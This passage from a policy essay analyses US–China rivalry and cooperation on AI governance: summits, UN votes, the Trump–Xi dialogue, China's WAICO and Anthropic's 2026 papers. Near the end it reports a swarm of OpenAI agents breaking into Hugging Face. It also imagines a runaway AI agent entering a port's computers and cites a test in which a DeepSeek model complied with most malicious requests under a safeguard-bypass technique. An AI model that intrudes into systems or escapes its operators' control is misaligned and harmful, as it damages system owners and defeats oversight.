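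China had good reasons to sign the Paris statement. At Bletchley, Wu had asked for help in closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and the Paris text addressed that gap directly. The statement was not binding and did not cover military systems. Signing also aligned China with France, India, Japan and most of Europe when the United States did not sign, a diplomatic benefit that did not depend on what China thought of the text.

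The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement for different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance". ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* reports that Britain also thought it did not go far enough on national security. Vice President JD Vance instead warned at the summit against "excessive regulation", DW (2025) reports.

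Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He argued that building, not worrying about safety, would win the future. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asked for safety rules, because the rules might protect the company instead of the public.

His other main target was authoritarian governments, which he accused of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda abroad. He warned other countries that cheap, subsidised equipment, such as surveillance cameras and 5G hardware, would give such governments a hold over their information networks. These examples left little doubt that he mainly meant China. He promised that Washington would protect its AI and chips from theft and misuse, work with allies to extend those protections and stop adversaries from gaining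 threatening capabilities. He also said the United States led the world in AI and intended to keep doing so.

Vance's speech is strong evidence for three of the four claims. He wanted American technology to be the world's standard choice (ambition), warned other countries against Chinese partners (exclusion), and promised to keep advanced capabilities from adversaries (denial). He gave national security as the reason for denial, and some of the abuses he described are real.

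Vance's speech hardly fits the claim that the West uses AI safety as a pretext, since he belittled fears about safety. He came close to accusing AI companies of using safety as a pretext, although he thought the victims were smaller competitors and the public.

Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. Its stated reasons were consistent with its focus on dangerous capabilities since Bletchley. But it refused on the same day as its closest ally, and a wish to please Washington could also explain the decision. Computer Weekly describes strong criticism of both governments.

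The Paris summit also weakens the objection that China could only endorse other people's agendas. France and India led the summit, and its statement emphasized access and development, which Beijing had been talking about since 2023. Crediting China with the change would be too generous, since India and many poorer countries wanted the same thing and France was also eager to attract investment. Still, by 2025 the American government liked the agenda less than the Chinese government did.

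### New Delhi and the value of a signature

India, which at times has tense relations with both Washington and Beijing, hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The summit's declaration came out on Saturday, a day later than most people expected. By then both the United States and China had endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that Britain also endorsed it.

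The first list of supporters had 86 countries and two international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a page on an Indian government information site, later gave a total of 91. The page describes the declaration as guided by a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all, which suggests that the hosts strongly influenced the text. Its subjects included access to computing resources, education, scientific research, economic growth, security and trust. The declaration contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

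The declaration also stressed respect for national sovereignty, a principle Washington and Beijing both like, so each could sign without giving up anything. American officials invoke it against international regulators, and Chinese officials against foreign criticism of their political system.

The American signature committed Washington to very little. Michael Kratsios told delegates at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, and he saw no contradiction, since a voluntary text binds nobody. China's signature committed Beijing to just as little. The joint endorsement is weak evidence against the exclusion claim, because Washington was willing to appear on a list with Beijing, but it is no evidence that either government fears catastrophe.

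The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the texts moved away from catastrophic harm. China signed the strongest general warning, at Bletchley, and the two later texts on access and development. It did not sign the ministerial plan in Seoul to define severe risks. The United States signed that plan under Biden but refused a much vaguer statement in Paris under Trump. A critic relying on signatures alone could accuse either government of caring about safety only when convenient.

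## UN votes and direct talks between Washington and Beijing

Since 2024, Washington and Beijing have accepted more from each other at the United Nations and in direct talks than their speeches suggest. They had to settle the wording between them, whereas at the AI summits a host wrote the text and the guests decided whether to sign it. But most of what they accepted is vague, and none of it limits how either country develops civilian AI.

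### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI without a vote on 21 March 2024, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. Its key phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, came from the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Chinese theorists would recognise the UN's adoption of an American phrase, with China's support, as an example of discourse power.

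The resolution covers only civilian AI, and much of it is about economic development. It also asks states to stop using AI systems that they can't operate in line with human rights law, and China accepted that wording. An American official told Reuters that the negotiators had dealt with China, Russia and Cuba, among others, and that some conversations had been heated.

China introduced its own resolution that summer, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July, again without a vote, and the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors. The text calls for an open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats can cite against export controls. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, praised the American role in the negotiations but still objected to American restrictions on technology.

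Co-sponsorship did not commit either government to much, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Washington issued new chip controls that December despite having co-sponsored a call for non-discriminatory business. But it could have let the Chinese text pass without co-sponsoring it and kept its own text among allies. The exchange therefore counts against the exclusion claim for that year and that forum. It provides little evidence on whether safety was a pretext, because catastrophic risk is at most a minor theme in both resolutions.

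### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance as part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on technology. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from any one country. Every year they summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but under the resolution they must not prescribe policy. Governments, companies and researchers then discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and the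 panel does not cover military AI.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and most of America's allies voted in favour. The members included two Americans and two Chinese. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the American mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it preferred to work with like-minded nations.

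Lovelace's reasons support the exclusion claim, since she objected to the UN partly because governments like China's have influence there. Her vote also indirectly supports the ambition claim, because a government willing to accept rules from a body it doesn't lead would presumably have accepted a yearly summary of research. By September, when Gold described Washington as isolated at the UN over AI rules, this refusal had separated it from its allies as well as from China.

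The vote counts against the view that Washington uses catastrophic risk as cover for writing global rules. An international panel with a mandate to report on AI's dangers would have been useful for that purpose, but the United States opposed it. Beijing's yes vote does not prove that it worries about those dangers, because the panel has no power over Chinese laboratories and China usually does well in a forum where developing countries hold most of the votes.

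### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, the White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and had supported the UN as the main channel for governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

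Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the commitment. The White House said the leaders' understanding on AI risk built on the Geneva talks and the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, so Biden gave up nothing by repeating the promise in Lima. The public commitment was new for Beijing, but it probably gave up little too, because Xi insists on personal control of the armed forces and has no obvious wish to let software make a launch decision. Neither country can check the other's promise without inspecting its nuclear command system, which neither would allow.

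### The September 2026 agreement

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. According to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026), Trump told reporters that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* points out that neither government's account of the meeting mentioned competition over technology, the issue that divides them most. In *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, Esposito (2026) saw a shared interest in preventing non-state actors from releasing dangerous models, but left open whether verifiable treaties would follow.

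The first formal exchange took place in New York that September as part of the trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, and China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). This was an unusual setting for a safety discussion because the same two officials were negotiating tariffs.

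Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he said in the White House talks that the two countries could compete but had more reason to cooperate, and that they should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. The remark about guarding was probably about chip controls. He also called for joint efforts against the misuse of AI and for humans to keep control of it.

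The visit produced two results on AI: a regular government dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists them together as the seventh of eight outcomes. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum soon on preventing and handling crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, but quotes analysts who say the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

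The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new term. If so, Beijing dropped it within a day. The difference shows how much each government wants to choose its own terms, even in a text about cooperation.

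### What happened in Shenzhen

The White House had promised another exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing had promised one "in November". At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, alongside the APEC summit, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador, called for wider cooperation in trade and technology at the same dinner, according to Phoenix TV's *美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

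Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

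Bessent claimed more the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He listed this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. But his two phrases describe different promises. A missile defence system that fires by itself because its operators have only seconds to react would break a rule about "any" decision. A rule about "major" actions might allow both that system and a drone that chooses its own target.

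The Chinese account of the meeting contains no military agreement of either kind. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to communicate and coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. Xinhua attributes this to him alone and does not list it among the points both sides agreed on. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua used "super intelligence" this time, but only when reporting Trump's remarks.

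| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum, September | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | Bessent: humans must be involved | No agreement reported |
| Other results on AI, Shenzhen | Trump: minimum guardrails, undefined | Xi: prevent safety risks, keep human control |

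Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. Xi may have said something that Bessent took for assent, or he may have agreed to a principle that Chinese officials did not want to publish. But both governments reported the nuclear commitment made in Lima, so an agreement that only one of them mentions deserves less trust. In February 2026, both had also declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

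It is also unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a proper session. Xinhua's account and the reports of Trump's and Bessent's interviews describe a conversation between the leaders, but none mentions a separate meeting of AI officials or any comparison of testing methods. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the dialogue.

### Cooperation on accidents, rivalry over rules

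An incident channel is easier to agree on than a rule about AI because it doesn't require either side to give up an advantage. If an American company lost control of an AI agent and it got into a Chinese port's computers, officials in Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered an attack, and they might retaliate before they found out. A quick warning from Washington could prevent that. Washington could send it without relaxing chip controls or accepting a Chinese technical standard, and Beijing would only have to believe that American leaders want to avoid a war.

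Berkowitz notes that some people compare the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but kept building nuclear weapons for decades. Bessent similarly said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

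The talks therefore do not affect the denial claim, since Washington tightened chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. They do weaken a broad version of the exclusion claim, because the United States has accepted China as an equal partner in a forum on AI risk, although China is still outside the network of safety institutes. Some Chinese commentators hope to use that position for more than preventing accidents. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) criticises technology barriers and suggests the dialogue could help build global rules. Such rules would come from a forum of only two countries, and Beijing objects to exclusive groups when other countries form them.

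Sceptics can point out that neither government has committed itself to much. Berkowitz observes that nobody has said publicly which incidents would call for a warning or what a warning would have to contain. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, similarly complains that neither side has explained the military pledge. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A communication line is also useful only if somebody answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

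These agreements provide almost no evidence of sincerity, because a government that privately thought catastrophic risk was nonsense could have made every one of them. The channel could still be useful, since a warning about a runaway system would help even if the sender had signed the agreement for show. Using it would be riskier than creating it was, because a government that reported a serious accident would be admitting to its main rival that one of its laboratories had lost control of a system, and revealing something about what that system could do.

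## China's own proposals for global AI rules

Beijing also wants to write global rules for AI. Since October 2023 it has published a set of principles called the Global AI Governance Initiative and an Action Plan for carrying them out, and it has founded an international organisation in Shanghai. These steps are as much evidence of ambition as American plans to lead on standards. But Beijing justifies its bid mainly by the needs of poorer countries and gives catastrophic risk little attention.

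### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Bletchley summit was two weeks away, and Washington had tightened its chip export controls the day before.

Under its sovereignty clause, those who supply AI abroad should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws." A Chinese company offering a chatbot in Germany would have to follow German privacy law, and an American company doing so in China would have to follow Chinese censorship rules. Beijing also opposes using AI to spread disinformation or to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". A foreign government's faked election video would clearly break that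 rule, but a foreign chatbot that answers truthfully about a banned protest might break it too, because the text doesn't specify who decides what counts as interference. Huang notes that in 2022 China had asked for regulation suited to "national conditions". He expected the new, separate principle of sovereignty to become central to China's AI diplomacy.

China also says every country should have equal rights in AI, whatever its size, power or "social system". Including social systems means that one-party states can't be excluded for their politics. China also wants countries to share AI technology on open-source terms. Huang's editors found this proposal awkward because China's internet regulator had recently banned Hugging Face, the American site where developers share open models.

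The Initiative addresses supply separately from the equal right to develop AI, since that right does not oblige anyone to sell the necessary chips. It opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which plainly describes American export controls. That wording would also cover the rare earth controls that Beijing announced two years later.

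The Initiative objects to exclusive groups only if they form to obstruct other countries' AI development. Members of the network of AI safety institutes could reply that comparing test methods doesn't obstruct anyone. Beijing could also found its own group without breaking the principle.

On safety, China proposes testing AI according to levels of risk, with stricter management for riskier systems. It also calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and on countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Huang saw a resemblance to American, British and European proposals. These clauses address both main sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control, but the text leaves out details needed to make them work: how the risk levels are defined, who would do the testing and what should happen to a system that fails.

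China's signature on a principle deserves as much caution as America's, because some of the other wording in its proposals conflicts with its conduct. China opposes AI that discriminates by ethnicity, although companies in Xinjiang had developed systems to identify people's race from their faces. It counts democracy and freedom among humanity's common values but does not mention human rights by name. Huang gives an earlier example from 2021, when China signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have banned its own practices.

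The last clause supports talks within the United Nations on "an international institution to govern AI". Washington now rejects any such body outright.

### The declared aim of leading on standards

On the day of the launch, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said openly that the Initiative "draws up blueprints for relevant international discussions and rule-making", Global Times reported. Two weeks later, in the same week as the Bletchley summit, the national cybersecurity standards committee held a conference. Gao Lin, who ran the internet regulator's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed there that the Initiative should guide the writing of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. This could turn a diplomatic text into technical requirements. Gao also wanted officials to promote the Initiative at major events.

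Gao was following an established policy. Xi had been asking officials to seek more discourse power for China since 2014, and the 2021 national outline on standardisation called for China to play a larger part in setting international standards. Beijing's ambition to shape global rules is thus about as well documented as Washington's, although Chinese officials tend to describe their aim as representation, while the US Commerce Department speaks of dominance.

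### The 2025 Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang announced the Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own. In *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), ANSI, the US member of ISO, interprets the Chinese plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape global AI governance.

One of the 13 points in *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) is mainly about safety. Most are about economic development, with proposals for data centres, clean power, shared data and the use of AI in farming, schools and hospitals. The safety point calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, more research on how models work, and shared information and emergency response when something goes wrong. These steps are more practical than the Initiative's, but the plan drops the earlier references to terrorists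 and to keeping AI under human control, and mentions only "controllability".

The plan supports standards work at the ITU, ISO and IEC, where Chinese companies already take part. It also proposes a "unified computing power standard system" and common measures of AI's energy and water use. A shared way of describing computing power could help Chinese chipmakers, because customers could more easily combine Chinese chips with other suppliers' products. It could also help poor countries avoid depending on one seller.

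The plan also encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" as part of their help to developing countries. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests, which would save a small regulator a great deal of work. The plan doesn't say which tests would count. If a regulator accepted a Chinese certificate based on China's domestic tests, it would be relying on a definition of safety that includes loyalty to "core socialist values".

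It calls the UN the "main channel" for governance and backs two UN bodies on AI that had not yet started work, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. For a year, no country publicly said it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, the eve of the next World AI Conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN secretary-general António Guterres attended. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN, and China Economic Review's *China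 establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system.

More countries joined within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, counting Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. A 38th had joined by August. No G7 or EU country is on SESEC's list, and neither is India. The members include dictatorships, such as Cuba, Iran, Belarus and Myanmar, and democracies, such as Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Senegal. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes that China has never joined.

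WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit observers. SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as building AI capacity in member countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. These don't include inspecting laboratories, licensing models or punishing members. The magazine feature *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) says WAICO's purpose is to standardise AI rules around the globe. That goes well beyond the three priorities, though a working group could draft model rules later.

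The organisation has barely begun to operate. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua reported that three days later Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China was the first country to ratify it and would push to get the organisation running.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. China accounts for a large part of both, and most of the other members have limited technological capabilities. China will be hard to outvote in practice, whatever the voting rules turn out to be, because it is the host country and has most of the members' AI companies. The United States would have a similar advantage in a group without China.

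### Open models, training and equipment

Governments can also spread their preferred rules through products. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, has released more than 460 open models in its Qwen family, and that developers have built over 300,000 variants from them. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that Qwen passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama in 2026.

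Download counts are a crude measure, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of its downloads over the past year at 41 per cent, the largest of any country. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models, using a combination of downloads, derivatives, performance and market share, and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

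A developer who builds on Qwen learns its tools, trains colleagues on them and writes software that depends on its formats. Changing to another model then takes time and money. But this influence is weaker than it looks from the download figures. Once a hospital in Lusaka has the weights on its own machines, Alibaba can't switch the model off or see what patients type, and a local engineer can retrain it. The supplier of a closed model and its government keep more control, which is how Washington could restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

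At the July conference Xi also pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If these were split equally among only WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year. That is a small number for Brazil but could matter to a regulator with a dozen technical staff. Someone who learns to sort AI risks by a Chinese framework may well use it when drafting a law at home.

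Equipment creates the most lasting ties. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) describes Chinese exports of 5G networks and facial recognition systems across four continents. Huawei is now critical to the AI infrastructure of several countries, which gives Beijing some leverage over how they use it. Basu mentions allegations that Chinese suppliers left hidden access for spies. He also says one reason for the sales is that Chinese equipment is often cheaper and quicker to install than Western alternatives.

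The 2026 conference promoted both trade and diplomacy. The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended, not completed, purchases, 25 per cent more than a year earlier. A vice-mayor called the conference China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI. On its opening day, Chinese ministries issued a plan for AI cooperation abroad that covers data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), also from the Shanghai government.

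### The American and Chinese bids compared

| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Dominance of international AI standards; a world that runs on American technology | A fairer system in which developing countries have more say |
| Forum | Standards bodies, groups of partners and the market; no UN authority over AI | The UN as "main channel", with WAICO beside it |
| Entry condition | Usually an invitation or partner status; no Chinese-controlled companies in the export packages | Any state may join WAICO |
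| Commercial interest | Sales of chips, data centres, models and applications | Sales of equipment and applications; wide use of Chinese open models |
| Catastrophic-risk content | Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, while some officials dismiss existential risk | Human control and terrorist misuse in the Initiative; general safety testing in the Action Plan |

Chinese and American commercial interests are close to identical, since each government hopes to shape the rules and also helps its companies find customers. WAICO is supposed to match governments that want AI with suppliers, and the American export programme introduces its chosen companies to foreign governments.

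Chinese officials address catastrophic risk more in speeches than in regulation. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause on the largest models, heard Xi's speech in July. According to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*, he reportedly told someone nearby that he could have written the part about safety himself. The same article calls Chinese regulation inadequate because it concentrates on harm to consumers, children and businesses and does little about large-scale dangers. American rules also have gaps, but California, Illinois and New York have gone further than the federal government and now require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

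Safety plays too small a part in Beijing's bid to be a good pretext for it. Development is the closer Chinese equivalent of the Western safety argument. A sceptic could ask whether concern for the Global South is a pretext for selling equipment and collecting votes, just as Chinese critics ask whether concern about catastrophe is a pretext for containment. As with the safety argument, self-interest would not prove the concern insincere. Beijing benefits from closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, but the gap is real, and an official can want to close it for both reasons.

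### Censorship and the open door

Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk argued in May 2026 that Chinese AI governance carries the Communist Party's political preferences abroad, because Chinese regulators view a model's safety primarily as regime security. Their best evidence is a safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry. Its "content safety" category tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, history and major national policies. If other countries adopted such a test, an American company would have to make its model give approved answers on Taiwan or lose access to those markets.

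So far that is only a risk. The benchmark is Chinese, and neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan asks other countries to copy its political questions. Basu's more immediate worry is that a Chinese model might refuse to discuss the right to protest wherever people use it. Retraining an open model could remove some of these refusals, but a ministry that installs one without retraining it will probably get them too. Basu also notes that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread in democracies such as India and Indonesia mainly for domestic reasons, rather than in imitation of China.

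Wong and Fedasiuk also object on commercial grounds. They expect the spread of Chinese standards to help Chinese companies export and to raise costs for American ones, and they want Washington to join international talks to protect its interests. Chinese critics say almost the same about American standards. Basu accepts the comparison, writing that China wants AI governance that suits it, much as the United States shaped internet governance around democratic values and the interests of Western companies.

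In *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University relays Beijing's defence that all parties are welcome to join WAICO. Wang and Jiang, researchers at the centre, complain that a few countries and companies have concentrated computing power, models and standard setting in their hands. At the conference, Guterres told delegates that AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

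The defence is strong for the UN, where Washington has a seat and a vote and has used both to object. Basu suspects that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN, but countries are supposed to win there by persuading a majority of governments. The defence is weaker for WAICO, which China proposed and hosts. A country that joins now accepts an agreement others have already settled, as China did when it endorsed G20 principles drawn from an OECD text. Basu also expects Beijing to use WAICO to prepare common positions before UN meetings. This is normal practice, as Western governments do the same in the G7, but it would make WAICO a bloc as well as an open forum.

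Joining WAICO does not mean adopting Beijing's views either. In May, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but two months later 28 other governments signed the agreement. His broader point may still hold, since many poorer countries use Chinese products while valuing human rights safeguards and ties with Europe and the United States. WAICO has announced no rule against this. The US State Department took a harder line in a letter it had drafted by August to the 35 signatories of its own AI statement. It warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and it had not been sent by mid-August.

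### Limits of the comparison

The two bids treat the other side's developers differently. Washington restricts the chips that Chinese developers need, while Chinese companies give away models that American developers can use freely. This is partly because the country with the best chips has something to withhold, while a challenger gains by giving things away. China has also used export controls on rare earths, where it has the advantage. Whatever the motives, the chip restrictions give Chinese laboratories a grievance about computing power that no American laboratory shares.

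China censors AI models more heavily than the United States does. The Trump administration has put political conditions on the models that federal agencies buy, but an American company can still sell a model that criticises the president. A Chinese company needs the regulator's approval before it can launch any model. A global rule that extended China's system to other countries would do harm that American dominance in, say, cybersecurity standards would not.

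Beijing's ambition therefore doesn't refute the Chinese complaint about Washington. American officials did say they wanted to write the rules, whatever Chinese officials want. At most, Beijing's ambition shows that some Chinese critics object to losing the contest rather than to the contest itself. Neither side can use the other's ambition to excuse its own conduct. A Chinese official can't cite Raimondo to justify a test with questions about Taiwan, and an American official can't cite WAICO to justify keeping China out of work on shared dangers.

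Neither government can claim that it was only responding to the other. Xi asked for discourse power in 2014, seven years before Raimondo's speech, and American officials shaped the rules of the internet in the 1990s, when China had little choice but to accept them.

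## When one text argues for both safety and an American lead

A Chinese critic usually has to combine statements by different officials, or by the same official in different years, to find both safety and rivalry in American policy. Anthropic combined the two itself in a May 2026 paper, which urged Washington to do more to hold back Chinese AI, and in the September essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

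### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and "democracies set the rules and norms around AI." In the second, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

Anthropic wants the first scenario and recommends that Washington adopt three policies to reach it. The first is to stop Chinese laboratories from getting American chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The second is to punish Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation, and the third is to promote exports of American AI.

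Anthropic states both the ambition and the denial openly. It writes that tighter controls would lower the limit on China's computing power and "correspondingly slow their AI advances". It also hopes that Chinese companies will end up competing for customers only in a few autocracies. All three policies would also help Anthropic's business. Washington was already promoting exports, and in November it restricted the renting of chips through foreign data centres, as Anthropic had asked. The company's and the government's positions overlap, but this doesn't show who persuaded whom.

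Most of the paper's case against a Chinese lead is about repression and war. Anthropic argues that dictatorships have always needed people to watch and punish others, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. The paper's shorter safety argument is that if Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

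Anthropic also thinks Chinese laboratories are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results by the previous year, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI, the agency that ran the test, is also tasked with promoting American dominance in AI standards, but the gap is large and anyone can repeat the test on an open model. These figures describe laboratories' practices, and Anthropic acknowledges that more Chinese researchers are worrying about safety.

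Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but believes the prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage." It argues that a lead gives Washington leverage and more influence over safety in China. It offers no historical example, and the nuclear record is not encouraging. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. AI may turn out differently, but calling a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states" does little to calm Chinese fears of being left permanently behind.

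### What Amodei asked for in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asks American laboratories to slow down, which the May paper does not. Amodei gives two reasons for the change: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He uses "pacing" to mean continuing to train models while giving developers enough time to make them safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it.

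His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", paying attention to how anyone could verify compliance.

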